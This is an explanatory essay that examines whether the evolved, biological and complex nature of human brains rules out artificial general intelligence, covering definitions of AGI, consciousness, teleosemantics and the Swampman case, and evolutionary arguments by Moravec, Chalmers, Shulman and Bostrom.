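# Does the biological origin of human intelligence make artificial general intelligence impossible?

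## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that matches or exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks, such as holding a conversation, planning a project or learning an unfamiliar subject. People often object that the brain is the most complicated thing anyone knows of and that evolution took billions of years to make it, so no machine will match it. This is the argument from biological origin. It concludes that AGI is impossible because human intelligence is evolved, biological or complicated.

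The usual reply is that evolution, a physical process with no designer, produced general intelligence. Human brains are therefore an existence proof, an actual case showing that something is possible.

Published versions of the objection vary in strength. The philosopher Dorothea Olkowski, in *The brain is not a computer*, argues that a computer's yes/no logic cannot capture signalling in the brain, which involves too much chemistry and too much of the rest of the body. *The human brain is not a machine*, a Straits Times column, cites scientists who find the computer a poor metaphor for the brain's "immensely complex, interrelated biological workings". *Why brains beat AI*, a forum post, makes the weaker claim that the brain might keep its lead because it probably has thousands of information-processing mechanisms that AI lacks, and because it keeps rewiring itself while an AI's architecture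 stays fixed. This is a claim about which is ahead, so it is compatible with AGI arriving later.

Most everyday versions of the claim mix together three ideas about brains: that they are complicated, that they evolved, and that they are alive. Each idea leads to a different argument. The first argument is that nobody can describe a brain accurately enough to reproduce what it does. The second is that the evolutionary search that produced human intelligence was too long and vast for anyone to repeat. The third is that only something that makes and maintains itself can be intelligent in the full sense.

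Something can be complicated, alive or evolved without being all three. A hurricane is complicated, but it isn't alive and didn't evolve by natural selection. A bacterium is alive and evolved, but it is far simpler than a brain. The reply from evolution also answers some of the three claims better than others. Someone who thinks that only living things can be generally intelligent can accept the whole reply and keep that view, since brains are alive.

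### What counts as AGI

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there". The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), noted that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. Much of the disagreement between people who think AGI is already here and people who think it can never exist is probably about what the term means.

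Many definitions of AGI are based on performance. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and the storage of long-term memories. Each ability counts for 10%, and a score of 100% means AGI. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over a century by studying which test results correlate. The tests are adapted from ones psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in October 2025, with zero for storing long-term memories, though OpenAI has released stronger models since. The score doesn't depend on physical skills or on what the system is made of.

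Other researchers define AGI differently. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts definitions by the achievement each requires. This might be doing tasks, replacing paid labour, showing a human profile on psychological tests (as in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition) or learning new skills efficiently, which the AI researcher François Chollet designed his ARC-AGI puzzles to measure. Aguilera Briones then tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against each kind of definition. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. Newer models do much better on Chollet's puzzles, so the results may have changed, but the definitions still measure different things.

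People also confuse how general a system is with how good it is. The science writer George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text) were general despite being barely articulate. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the more basic objection that human cognition isn't general in any meaningful way, so matching it is a strange target for something called "general" intelligence.

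These definitions concern what a system does, or how quickly it learns to do it, but people who argue that AGI is impossible often mean something stricter. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) adopt a list of requirements that includes reasoning and learning, but also common sense, coping with ill-defined situations and setting one's own goals. They write that a truly general AI would have to be capable of wanting something. In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) argues that neural networks cannot become AGI at any scale because their architecture is insufficient for "genuine understanding", however complex their behaviour gets.

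Human-likeness is another strict standard. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) express "human-like or human-level" cognition as a learning problem. An engineer samples how people behave in various situations and has to find an algorithm whose behaviour roughly resembles theirs. A system that did every task well, but not in the way people do, could fail this standard.

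Landgrebe and Smith seem to set the most demanding standard. As the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport reads them in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), they want something close to a perfect emulation of human intelligence. An emulation reproduces a system's internal steps as well as its behaviour, while a simulation reproduces the behaviour but may use different steps. A calculator that prints the right answers simulates a clerk doing long division, but it would have to work down the same columns to emulate the clerk. Rapaport thinks that most AI researchers are after simulation. He adds that human intelligence covers a range, and that an AGI only has to fall somewhere within it.

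A proof that no machine can emulate a brain, or want anything, would not settle whether a machine without those features could still do nearly every cognitive task as well as a person. Roli and colleagues think that general intelligence depends on improvising with whatever is to hand, and that improvising depends on having goals of one's own. But they also allow that algorithms might reach "quite impressive and general abilities" without being AGI in their sense, so it is hard to tell how much they and someone like Rapaport disagree about what machines will be able to do.

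### Intelligence and consciousness

Intelligence concerns what a system can do, while consciousness concerns whether it has any experience, meaning whether being that system feels like anything. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI for consciousness, treats the two as independent in principle. A person in a state of drugged bliss, for example, has plenty of experience but isn't doing anything that takes intelligence.

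Most scientists take present AI to have roughly the opposite combination, ability without experience. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) describes AI systems that are fast acquiring language, vision and memory, and reports broad agreement that none of them is conscious. It also discusses biological naturalism, the view that consciousness occurs only in the right kind of biological system, so that computer chips will never have it. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) defends a view of this sort, arguing that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) have since argued, in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, that intelligence alone isn't enough for experience. None of this counts against AGI. If anything, the last point presupposes that a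 system could have intelligence without experience.

Olkowski's essay slides from the question of what a machine could feel to the question of what it could do. She argues against the idea that thought is computation and that silicon could therefore replicate the mind. Her evidence is that consciousness arises in the brainstem, the oldest part of the brain, and that body chemistry and emotion shape it throughout. If she is right, that is a reason to doubt that a chip could feel anything. To conclude anything about what a chip could do, she would also need the premise that nothing can perform the tasks thinking people perform without that sort of consciousness.

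Some writers do supply the premise. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose holds that intelligence requires understanding, which requires awareness. In a talk, *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law*, Penrose (2019) used examples from chess and mathematics to argue that conscious understanding is distinct from computation. Because this view ties intelligence to awareness, evidence about what machines can do bears on it. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists among recent AI results a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. If the system that found the proof was not aware, hard mathematics requires less awareness than Penrose supposed.

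The two could still be linked in fact. Across the animal kingdom, richer experience seems to go with greater cognitive sophistication, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* leaves open whether that is an accident of evolution or a sign that both need the same architecture. *Naturalizing relevance realization* argues for a deep link. It traces agency, cognition and consciousness to an ability to pick out what matters, which it says all organisms have, from bacteria upwards, and no algorithm has.

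Ordinary usage doesn't settle what "AGI" means. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* uses "AGI" for broad capability and "strong AI" for consciousness or a true mind, but plenty of people don't make that distinction. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many who use the term "AGI" now mean either superhuman intelligence or something like whether the machine has a soul.

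### Two processes that nobody steers by hand

Natural selection works on populations. Organisms differ from one another, and parents pass some of these differences to their offspring. An inherited difference that helps organisms leave more offspring becomes more common in the next generation. Mutations, which are random changes in the genes, keep adding new differences, most of them useless or harmful. Over enough generations, the few useful ones accumulate into something as intricate as an eye or a brain, without anyone planning it.

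A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. Before training, the weights are more or less random, and so is the output. A training program then feeds in an example, say a passage of text with the next word hidden, and compares the network's prediction with the actual word. It calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, adjusts them all slightly, and moves on to the next example. Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting the next word well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Engineers write the training program and choose the data, but they don't write the rules the trained network uses to translate a sentence or find a bug, and they often can't say what those rules are.

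Evolution and training both produce working systems without anyone first understanding how those systems would work, which suggests that people may not have to understand intelligence before they can build it. The likeness has limits, however. Training calculates at every step which direction to adjust the model in, whereas natural selection involves no calculation of which mutation would help. Training also has a goal that people chose, which evolution did not. And language models learn from text that intelligent beings had already written, while evolution had nothing comparable to start from.

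### Who holds the view, and what hangs on it

Philosophers, theoretical biologists and cognitive scientists have all argued that AGI is out of reach, but they don't all mean the same thing. Something is possible in principle if neither logic nor the laws of nature rule it out, however much time or material it would take. It is feasible if people could do it with the time, materials and computing power they could realistically have. Landgrebe and Smith say flatly that AGI is impossible, for mathematical reasons. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that it is possible in principle but deny that it is feasible. Roli and colleagues limit their conclusion to algorithms, meaning anything an ordinary computer could run. Penrose thinks computation cannot produce conscious understanding, but he also thinks the brain obeys physical laws, which seems to leave open the possibility that a non-computational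 artificial device could produce it.

On the other side, Rapaport holds that Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most that AGI is impossible in practice with today's mathematics, and the philosopher David Chalmers has turned the reply from evolution into a formal argument for human-level AI. AI companies have mostly set the question aside. Genewein and colleagues write that many of the largest AI organisations have made human-level AGI a concrete target for the next decade.

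The answer makes a large difference to how worried people should be about AI, because much of the concern is about what comes after AGI. Genewein and colleagues examine several routes from AGI to superintelligence, which they describe as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. One route is AI that speeds up AI research. If AGI is impossible, so is anything beyond it, and the dangers that depend on either disappear. Landgrebe and Smith draw this conclusion in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which is subtitled *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. Roli and colleagues describe the writers who warn of existential risk as people who expect AGI soon.

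How reassuring the claim is depends on how it defines AGI. A machine that plans, persuades and writes software better than people do would be dangerous because of what it does, even if it lacked conscious experience or goals of its own choosing and so fell short of AGI in the strict senses. Some dangers don't require AGI under any definition. Mondaq's *Special Edition*, a business newsletter from the weeks after Astra's release, reports that OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown vulnerabilities and break into well-protected systems unaided.

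## The premise missing between a biological origin and impossibility

The argument from biological origin usually takes something like this form:

1. Human brains are generally intelligent.
2. Human brains evolved, are alive and are enormously complicated.
3. Therefore, nobody can build an artificial system that is generally intelligent.

Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Kidneys also evolved, and they are alive and complicated. The same reasoning would show that nobody can build a machine that filters blood, but dialysis machines do that.

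A valid version has to connect some feature of brains both to intelligence and to the limits of what people can build:

1. General intelligence requires a certain property, P.
2. No artificial system can have P.
3. Therefore, no artificial system can be generally intelligent.

Brains no longer appear in the argument, but we can still use them to check it. Human brains are generally intelligent, so P must be a property they have.

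Both premises are true only if general intelligence requires some property that no artificial system can have, and such a property is hard to find. No artificial system can have human grandparents, but general intelligence doesn't obviously require them. General intelligence probably requires a good memory, but computers can have one.

The four main candidates for P are complexity, a history of natural selection, living organisation (the way an organism makes and maintains itself) and biological material. If P is biological material, silicon chips clearly lack it, so the hard part is to show that intelligence requires it. If P is complexity, intelligence plausibly requires a lot of it, but engineers make complicated things too. Someone who relies on complexity therefore has to say which kind engineers cannot produce.

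Landgrebe and Smith try to supply the missing premise. In Rapaport's summary, they argue that the brain is a complex system, that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, and that nobody can model a complex system well enough to do that. Rapaport thinks this argument also lacks a premise. Landgrebe and Smith say that complex systems don't meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model. To conclude that no one will ever model a brain, they also need the premise that no other types exist.

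### Five senses of "impossible"

People who call AGI impossible could mean at least five different things:

- It might be logically impossible, meaning that it involves a contradiction. For example, no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a program existed, someone could use it to write another program that stops exactly when the first one predicts that it won't.
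- The laws of nature might rule it out. There is nothing contradictory about a machine that does work for ever without a source of energy, but physics doesn't allow one.
- It might be intractable, meaning that a procedure exists but its cost grows so fast that large cases are out of reach. Suppose a salesman wants the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 10 cities there are 181,440 routes to compare. With 60 there are nearly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Cleverer methods don't have to check every route, but no known method avoids explosive growth in every case.
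- It might be beyond known methods. Landgrebe and Smith write that we have no idea how to build a tiny motor that could withstand the flow of blood through the arteries.
- It might be impossible by a given date. Nobody can get to Mars by next month, because the journey takes longer than that.

Whether the biological origin of human intelligence makes AGI impossible is a question about the first two senses of "impossible". That origin will never change, so anything it rules out should stay ruled out. But if AGI is only beyond known methods, the obstacle is a lack of knowledge that people may later gain.

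Intractability is harder to classify. Faster computers don't remove it, so a proof that every way of building AGI is intractable would be nearly as discouraging as a law of nature. But such proofs apply only to a particular statement of a problem, and a problem that is intractable in general can have many easy cases. Rapaport points out that people solve some versions of the traveling salesman problem.

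Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport replies that they assert what he calls a "Logical Cannot" but support it with an "Epistemic Cannot", a claim about the methods people have now. Landgrebe and Smith cite the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable as an example of mathematical impossibility, but offer no comparable proof about AGI. They expect mathematicians to discover new types of model, but think the revolution needed to model complex systems won't happen, partly because leading physicists have ruled it out. Rapaport thinks people before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about understanding physics.

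### When does origin matter?

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging what something is like, or whether it is true, only by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream would be a poor reason to reject the structure, since chemists can test the structure without knowing how he thought of it.

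"Intelligence came from evolution, so only evolution can produce it" looks like the same mistake, though origins are sometimes relevant. They can be evidence, as when a rumour comes from a known liar, and some things count as what they are only because of where they came from.

Insulin is insulin whatever its origin. Since the 1980s, drug companies have made human insulin by putting the human gene into bacteria or yeast. It is the same molecule that the human pancreas makes, and it lowers blood sugar in the same way. A diamond is a crystal of carbon with a certain structure, so one from a factory is as much a diamond as one from a mine. Flight doesn't depend on origin either, since aircraft fly.

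A genuine banknote, by contrast, has to come from the central bank, so even a forger's atom-for-atom copy would be counterfeit. Likewise, a chemist's imitation of a 1990 Bordeaux wouldn't be a 1990 Bordeaux, even if no taster or laboratory could tell them apart, because a 1990 Bordeaux has to be made from grapes grown in Bordeaux and picked in 1990.

One way to tell which group something belongs to is to imagine a perfect copy with a different history and ask whether it still counts as the same thing. The answer can depend on the description, since a perfect copy of a mined diamond is still a diamond but not a mined one.

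If intelligence is an ability, then like insulin it isn't defined by its source. Someone who can plan a journey or find the flaw in a proof has that ability wherever it came from. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, a 2026 paper on using ideas from biology to build AI, notes that defining intelligence as flexible problem-solving doesn't exclude artificial systems. That doesn't show that anyone can build an intelligent one. People couldn't make insulin in 1900 either, though nothing in its definition ruled that out.

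If "human intelligence" means the intelligence of a member of our species, it might be defined by its origin, as a genuine banknote is. A perfect forgery isn't genuine, but it still buys groceries as long as nobody checks where it came from. Likewise, the claim that machines can't have human intelligence would be true by definition, but it wouldn't show any limit on what they can do.

### Teleosemantics and Swampman

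One philosophical theory, teleosemantics, does make history essential to something close to intelligence, the capacity of brain states to be about things. A belief that spring is coming is about spring, whereas a puddle isn't about anything. Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and others developed teleosemantics in the 1980s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), what a mental state is about depends, on such theories, at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that produce or use it. These theories usually take a thing's function to be whatever natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump, because pumping helped animals with hearts to survive.

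Bringing in history helps to explain mistakes. If a mental state simply represented whatever caused it, nobody could be wrong. For example, if Joan mistook a small fox for a cat, the fox would have caused her "cat" state, so the state would mean "cat or small fox" and she would be right. Functions solve the problem because a thing can fail to do what it is for. A damaged heart is still for pumping blood, and Joan's state can still be for detecting cats when a fox sets it off.

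Dretske's best-known example is a kind of ocean bacterium that needs to avoid oxygen. An earlier version of the Stanford entry describes how tiny magnets inside these bacteria steer them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into mud with little oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. If the magnets' function is to indicate where the safe mud is, they have misrepresented its location. But Dretske saw that their function might just be to indicate magnetic north, in which case they have misrepresented nothing. Philosophers still disagree about how precisely a history of selection can settle what a state means.

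If meaning requires history, something with no history can't mean anything. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined such a case in 1987, in a passage that opens Millikan's *On Swampkinds* (1996). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson thought Swampman couldn't recognise Davidson's friends, having never met them, and he didn't see how Swampman could mean anything by the sounds he makes or have any thoughts.

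Many people find this hard to believe, and treat Swampman as a counterexample to teleosemantics. Dretske tried to weaken the intuition with another story, in which a storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a replica of his old car. The needle on its "fuel gauge" doesn't move when the amount of fuel changes. Dretske thinks it would be wrong to call the gauge broken, because nobody designed it to do anything.

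Millikan and others argue that intuitions about Swampman are irrelevant. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical structure wouldn't be water, even if everyone called it that. Meaning may be historical by nature, as being someone's offspring is, in which case Swampman only has something that resembles meaning. Richmond, in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, defends the thought experiment against Millikan, arguing that such cases can illustrate how scientists reason even if they aren't examples of the kinds of thing scientists study. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, allows that Swampman's states come to have meaning, but holds that meaning always depends on structures whose reason for persisting gives them a function.

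Suppose that Millikan and Dretske are right about meaning. Someone could then use their theory to fill the gap in the argument from biological origin:

1. General intelligence requires internal states that mean something.
2. Internal states can get their meaning only from a history of selection.
3. No artificial system has such a history.
4. Therefore, no artificial system can be generally intelligent.

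#### Can training supply a history?

The third premise would be plausible if natural selection were the only source of functions, but most versions of the theory allow others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske allowed functions that come from conditioning, and David Papineau, another founder of the theory, allowed functions that come from learning. They had good reason to, since people can think about trams even though nobody's ancestors evolved a state for detecting them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that any theory that relies on evolutionary history alone will have difficulty accounting for language models, which perform complex cognitive tasks without having evolved.

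Training looks much like the learning these philosophers had in mind. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, in which a behaviour succeeds if it has the kind of outcome that helped create or reinforce it in the past. Shea accepts that either natural selection or learning from feedback can reinforce a behaviour.

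Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, make the most detailed case that language models qualify. For a state inside a model to be about something in the world, they require that it carry information about that thing and that a selection process have given it the function of carrying that information. They think the first condition is easy to meet. People write about the world, so their text carries information about it.

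For the second condition they appeal mainly to fine-tuning, which is further training after a model has learned to predict text. If judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the more truthful one, training makes the model more likely to give answers like those chosen. Internal states that track the facts survive this process because they do so, just as hearts survived natural selection because they pump blood. The model can still make mistakes, and the theory can explain why they count as mistakes.

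Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that learning to predict text can sometimes be enough. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Researchers found a pattern inside the network that encoded whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they changed the pattern so that a piece appeared to belong to the other player, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are an unusually easy case because, unlike ordinary text, they have fixed rules.

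Some dispute that this is the right sort of history. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, points out that teleosemantics gained its credibility by explaining animals without language, which evolution selected for things like feeding and fleeing. Training selects language models for producing adequate language, so he thinks their connection to the world derives from that of the people who rate their answers. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, similarly argues that fine-tuning makes a model's states represent what people believe rather than how things are, because if all the raters believe a false answer, training will reward it.

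This is a fair point about models that learn only from text and human ratings, but it doesn't apply to all artificial systems. Developers also train models to write code by running the code and rewarding the model if it works, and no rater's belief can make faulty code pass a well-designed test. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a later summary of their paper, give the example of robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, movements and the state of the robot's own body. Training preserves some of these models' internal states because those states help produce particular results in the physical world. The difference between this training and an animal learning to find food seems too small to support a claim about what every possible machine must lack.

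#### Can designers supply a function?

Another reply is that machines can get functions from the people who design them. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* uses Millikan's idea of a proper function to argue that a language model's outputs can be true or false because its programmers designed it to answer questions with true sentences. In the same way, a thermometer's reading can be wrong because somebody made the thermometer to measure temperature.

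This wouldn't satisfy everyone who accepts teleosemantics. The theory is meant to explain where meaning comes from, so it can't rely on functions that depend on a designer's thoughts, which already have meaning. A designed function gives a machine, at best, meaning borrowed from its designer. Whether that matters for AGI depends on whether a machine with borrowed meaning would be worse at what intelligent people do.

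#### Does ability require meaning?

The first premise, that general intelligence requires states that mean something, is the weakest if intelligence is a matter of performance. Everyone in the debate agrees that Swampman would behave exactly as Davidson would have. He would pass the same exams and write the same articles, even though no process of selection or learning had shaped him. So teleosemantics can be right about meaning without implying that anyone needs a history to perform well.

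A defender of the premise could object that this begs the question, because Swampman may not answer exam questions at all, but only make marks that other people take for answers. But then no exam, employer or opponent in a war could detect what he lacks. A machine in his position would be an AGI by any definition based on performance.

Some people who doubt that language models represent the world accept a similar conclusion. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system doesn't need states directed at the world to be competent in dealing with it, at least in the case of understanding. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that outputs need certain kinds of intention behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have the right kinds. If they're right, a longer or better training history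 wouldn't make the outputs meaningful unless it also produced those intentions. But someone could still repair a boiler by following instructions that lack literal meaning in this sense.

Swampman doesn't show that intelligence is easy to produce, because he exists only through an extremely unlikely coincidence. A long process of selection or learning may be the only realistic way to make anything like him. That would be a reason to think AGI takes a lot of searching or training, which is a claim about feasibility.

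### What counts as artificial

The word "artificial" is ambiguous too. Bui traces it to the Latin for "produced by human skill" and compares how different fields use it. In computing, it refers to systems that people design to simulate or replicate functions of intelligence. In synthetic biology, it covers engineered cells and genetic circuits, which blurs the line between natural and artificial. Bui notes that if only humans can make artificial things, an AI built by aliens wouldn't be artificial.

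Laboratories already grow small clumps of human brain tissue, called organoids, from stem cells. These fall far short of a whole brain, but suppose scientists one day grew a complete brain, or assembled one from cells, and it learned to do everything a person can do. It would be alive and made of biological material, but it would also be a product of human skill, which is what "artificial" originally meant. In that sense of the word, it would be an artificial general intelligence, and even a proof that intelligence requires living cells would show only that people have to make AGI from living cells, not that AGI is impossible.

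Such a brain might or might not have a history of selection, depending on how it was made. If scientists grew it from human cells, it would carry human DNA and so inherit the results of human evolution. If they somehow built it molecule by molecule, without copying anything that had evolved, it would be more like Swampman, except that it would have been made on purpose.

People could instead use "artificial" to mean "not alive". No artificial system could then have living organisation, but only because of how they define the word. Landgrebe and Smith similarly write that a machine, as generally understood, is inanimate and doesn't consist of living cells. Rapaport says this is about as true as saying that birds fly, since many birds don't. He adds that when Alan Turing asked in 1950 whether machines could think, the idea sounded like a contradiction because people practically defined machines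 as things that don't think. Even the philosopher John Searle, who argued that running a program can't give a machine the brain's causal powers, called our bodies and brains machines.

An argument for impossibility is clearer when it specifies which kind of system supposedly can't have general intelligence. Roli and colleagues argue that algorithms can't, which leaves open whether people could make a general intelligence that isn't an algorithm.

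## Evolution as proof that general intelligence can be produced

People who reject the argument from biological origin usually cite evolution as proof that general intelligence can be produced, rather than look for the argument's missing premise.

### From Moravec to Chalmers

Hans Moravec, then a roboticist at Stanford University, made an early version of this reply in his 1976 essay *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*. Under the heading "Harangue", he argued that nature's several examples of intelligence should make people confident of matching them "in short order". He compared them to the birds, bats and insects that showed heavier-than-air flight was possible before aeroplanes existed.

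He counted several examples because he thought intelligence had evolved separately in vertebrates and in molluscs, whose common ancestor had only a primitive net of nerves. He describes a film in which an octopus tries to reach a lobster in a corked fishbowl. The octopus repeatedly probes the bowl and retreats to its lair. Finally it wraps three arms around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls.

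Moravec also argued that evolution's successes should encourage engineers. The number of trials needed to find the best way to assemble something by trial and error grows exponentially with the number of parts. If a device has 12 parts and each could be any of 10 kinds, there are a trillion versions to try. Evolution and engineers both avoid searching them all by building in stages. Dividing the device into four sub-assemblies of three parts each leaves only 4,000 versions to try, plus the work of fitting the sub-assemblies together, though the result will probably be less efficient than the best of the trillion. Evolution's stages included proteins, cells and organs.

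Moravec argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978) that evolution faces the same limits as technology, so designing the equal of anything that has evolved can't be impossibly difficult. That seems right if "impossibly" is meant literally. But evolution had a whole planet and billions of years, so the argument gives little indication of how long the design would take.

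Moravec thought a lack of computing power was holding AI back. He estimated that computers were about a million times too slow to match a human nervous system, and thought the gap could close within a decade. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he instead expected the hardware in the 2020s. Others doubted that hardware was the main problem. The computer directory of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, contains a note from May 1976 called *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. According to the note, even a billion times more processing power would not guarantee human-level intelligence with the ideas of the time, but existing computers could reach it if programmed well enough. Both writers thought human-level AI was possible but disagreed about what was missing, and the evolution of octopus intelligence could not settle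 that question.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the reply numbered premises. In outline, his argument is:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and non-miraculously.
2. If evolution did that, then people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so he can set aside whether the AI would be conscious.

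Chalmers first states the argument without the words "mechanically and non-miraculously". Someone could then accept that evolution produced human intelligence but claim it had supernatural help, and so deny that people could do the same. With those words added, that person has to reject the first premise instead, as does someone who thinks evolution needed an extraordinary amount of luck.

One objection to the second premise remains, which is that even an entirely mechanical history can be too long and complicated for anyone to repeat. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky raised a version of this objection. In a reply to his commentators, also called *The Singularity* (2012), Chalmers answered that people don't have to repeat the whole history. They only need some process that produces an intelligent system, and it could take a quite different route. But he admitted that he had no conclusive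 argument, and he made evolution secondary to an argument that people will be able to emulate the brain.

A defeater, as Chalmers uses the word, is anything that stops intelligent beings from exercising their ability to create intelligent systems. Nuclear war, a ban on research, or a lack of interest could each be a defeater. If the word covered anything that might prevent human-level AI, the conclusion would be close to trivial, since it would mean only that there will be AI unless something prevents it. A law of nature that made AGI impossible wouldn't be a defeater, because people would then never have had the ability, and the second premise would be false. Chalmers accepts that the line between lacking an ability and being prevented from using it can blur. A shortage of resources, for example, might count as either.

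### What evolution does and doesn't prove

Moravec and Chalmers wanted to show that human-level AI is on its way. Someone who only wants to show that AGI is possible can make do with much less. At least five different conclusions are in play, each stronger than the last:

1. A physical system can be generally intelligent.
2. A process without foresight can produce a generally intelligent system.
3. An artefact can be generally intelligent.
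4. A digital computer can be generally intelligent.
5. People will build an AGI soon.

If evolution produced human intelligence by physical means alone, then a physical system can be generally intelligent, and a process without foresight can produce one. This holds even if intelligent life arose on only one planet in a trillion trillion, because anything that has happened must be consistent with the laws of nature.

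To conclude that an artefact can be generally intelligent, we also have to assume that people can, in principle, deliberately make what nature made without intending to. No known law of physics makes the behaviour of matter depend on whether someone arranged it deliberately. People could even use evolution itself. They could stock an empty planet with small wormlike animals and, for half a billion years, let only the cleverest in each generation breed. If the descendants became as intelligent as humans, people would have produced general intelligence deliberately.

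Nobody is going to do this, and some people would refuse to call the animals artefacts. General intelligence may also depend on some feature of living things that no artefact could share. So evolution doesn't strictly prove that an artefact can be generally intelligent, but it makes the idea plausible. Anyone who accepts that evolution is purely physical then has to explain what would prevent it.

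Evolution is much weaker evidence that digital computers could have general intelligence, because it produced brains made of cells. To apply the argument to digital computers, we would also have to show either that whatever brains do to be intelligent is computable, or that some computable process can do the same tasks in another way. Chalmers points out that even if Penrose is right that conscious understanding isn't computable, people might build an AGI that uses the quantum processes Penrose thinks the brain relies on instead of digital computation. The case for digital computers has to rest on other evidence, such as what neuroscientists learn about the brain and what programs turn out to be able to do.

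The claim that people will build an AGI soon needs the most evidence beyond the example of evolution. It depends on how hard the problem is, how much computing power it takes and whether people keep trying. Birds showed both the Romans and the Wright brothers that flight was possible, but the Romans had no engine. Moravec himself stressed that flight is "heartbreakingly difficult" without enough power for the weight.

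### Shulman and Bostrom's two arguments

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two ways of getting from evolution to the conclusion that human-level AI will come soon. They call one the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then building a machine with human-level intelligence isn't extremely difficult for engineers.
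4. If it isn't extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before long.
5. Therefore, engineers will do it before long.

Intelligence is "non-hard" to evolve, roughly, if small improvements lead all the way from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, so that intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In the hard case, workable designs are so rare that only one planet with life in 10<sup>1000</sup> ever produces it.

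The argument from evolutionary algorithms has the same first two premises, but it specifies a method, the genetic algorithm. This is a program that makes many variants of a candidate solution, scores them, and makes new variants from the best ones. The remaining premise is that computers will soon be fast enough for such programs to match, on a human timescale, all the relevant selection in our evolutionary past. If so, people could produce human-level intelligence by rerunning a version of evolution.

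Shulman and Bostrom treat the first premise as well established and grant that engineers will probably do whatever isn't extremely difficult. They are more cautious about the step from evolution to engineers. Believing that engineers can solve whatever was non-hard for evolution requires optimism about human ingenuity, and the evidence for that optimism can't come from evolution. But someone who expects engineers to solve even extremely difficult problems doesn't need an argument from evolution, so the argument is useful only to people who are moderately optimistic about engineers.

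The argument from evolutionary algorithms doesn't depend on that optimism, but it requires a great deal of computing power. Shulman and Bostrom found that a straightforward simulation of the relevant evolution would be infeasible even after another century of progress in hardware, and they doubted that shortcuts would reduce the computation enough. If they are right, that argument fails, but the argument from problem difficulty can still hold because it allows engineers to use any method, such as the training behind today's language models.

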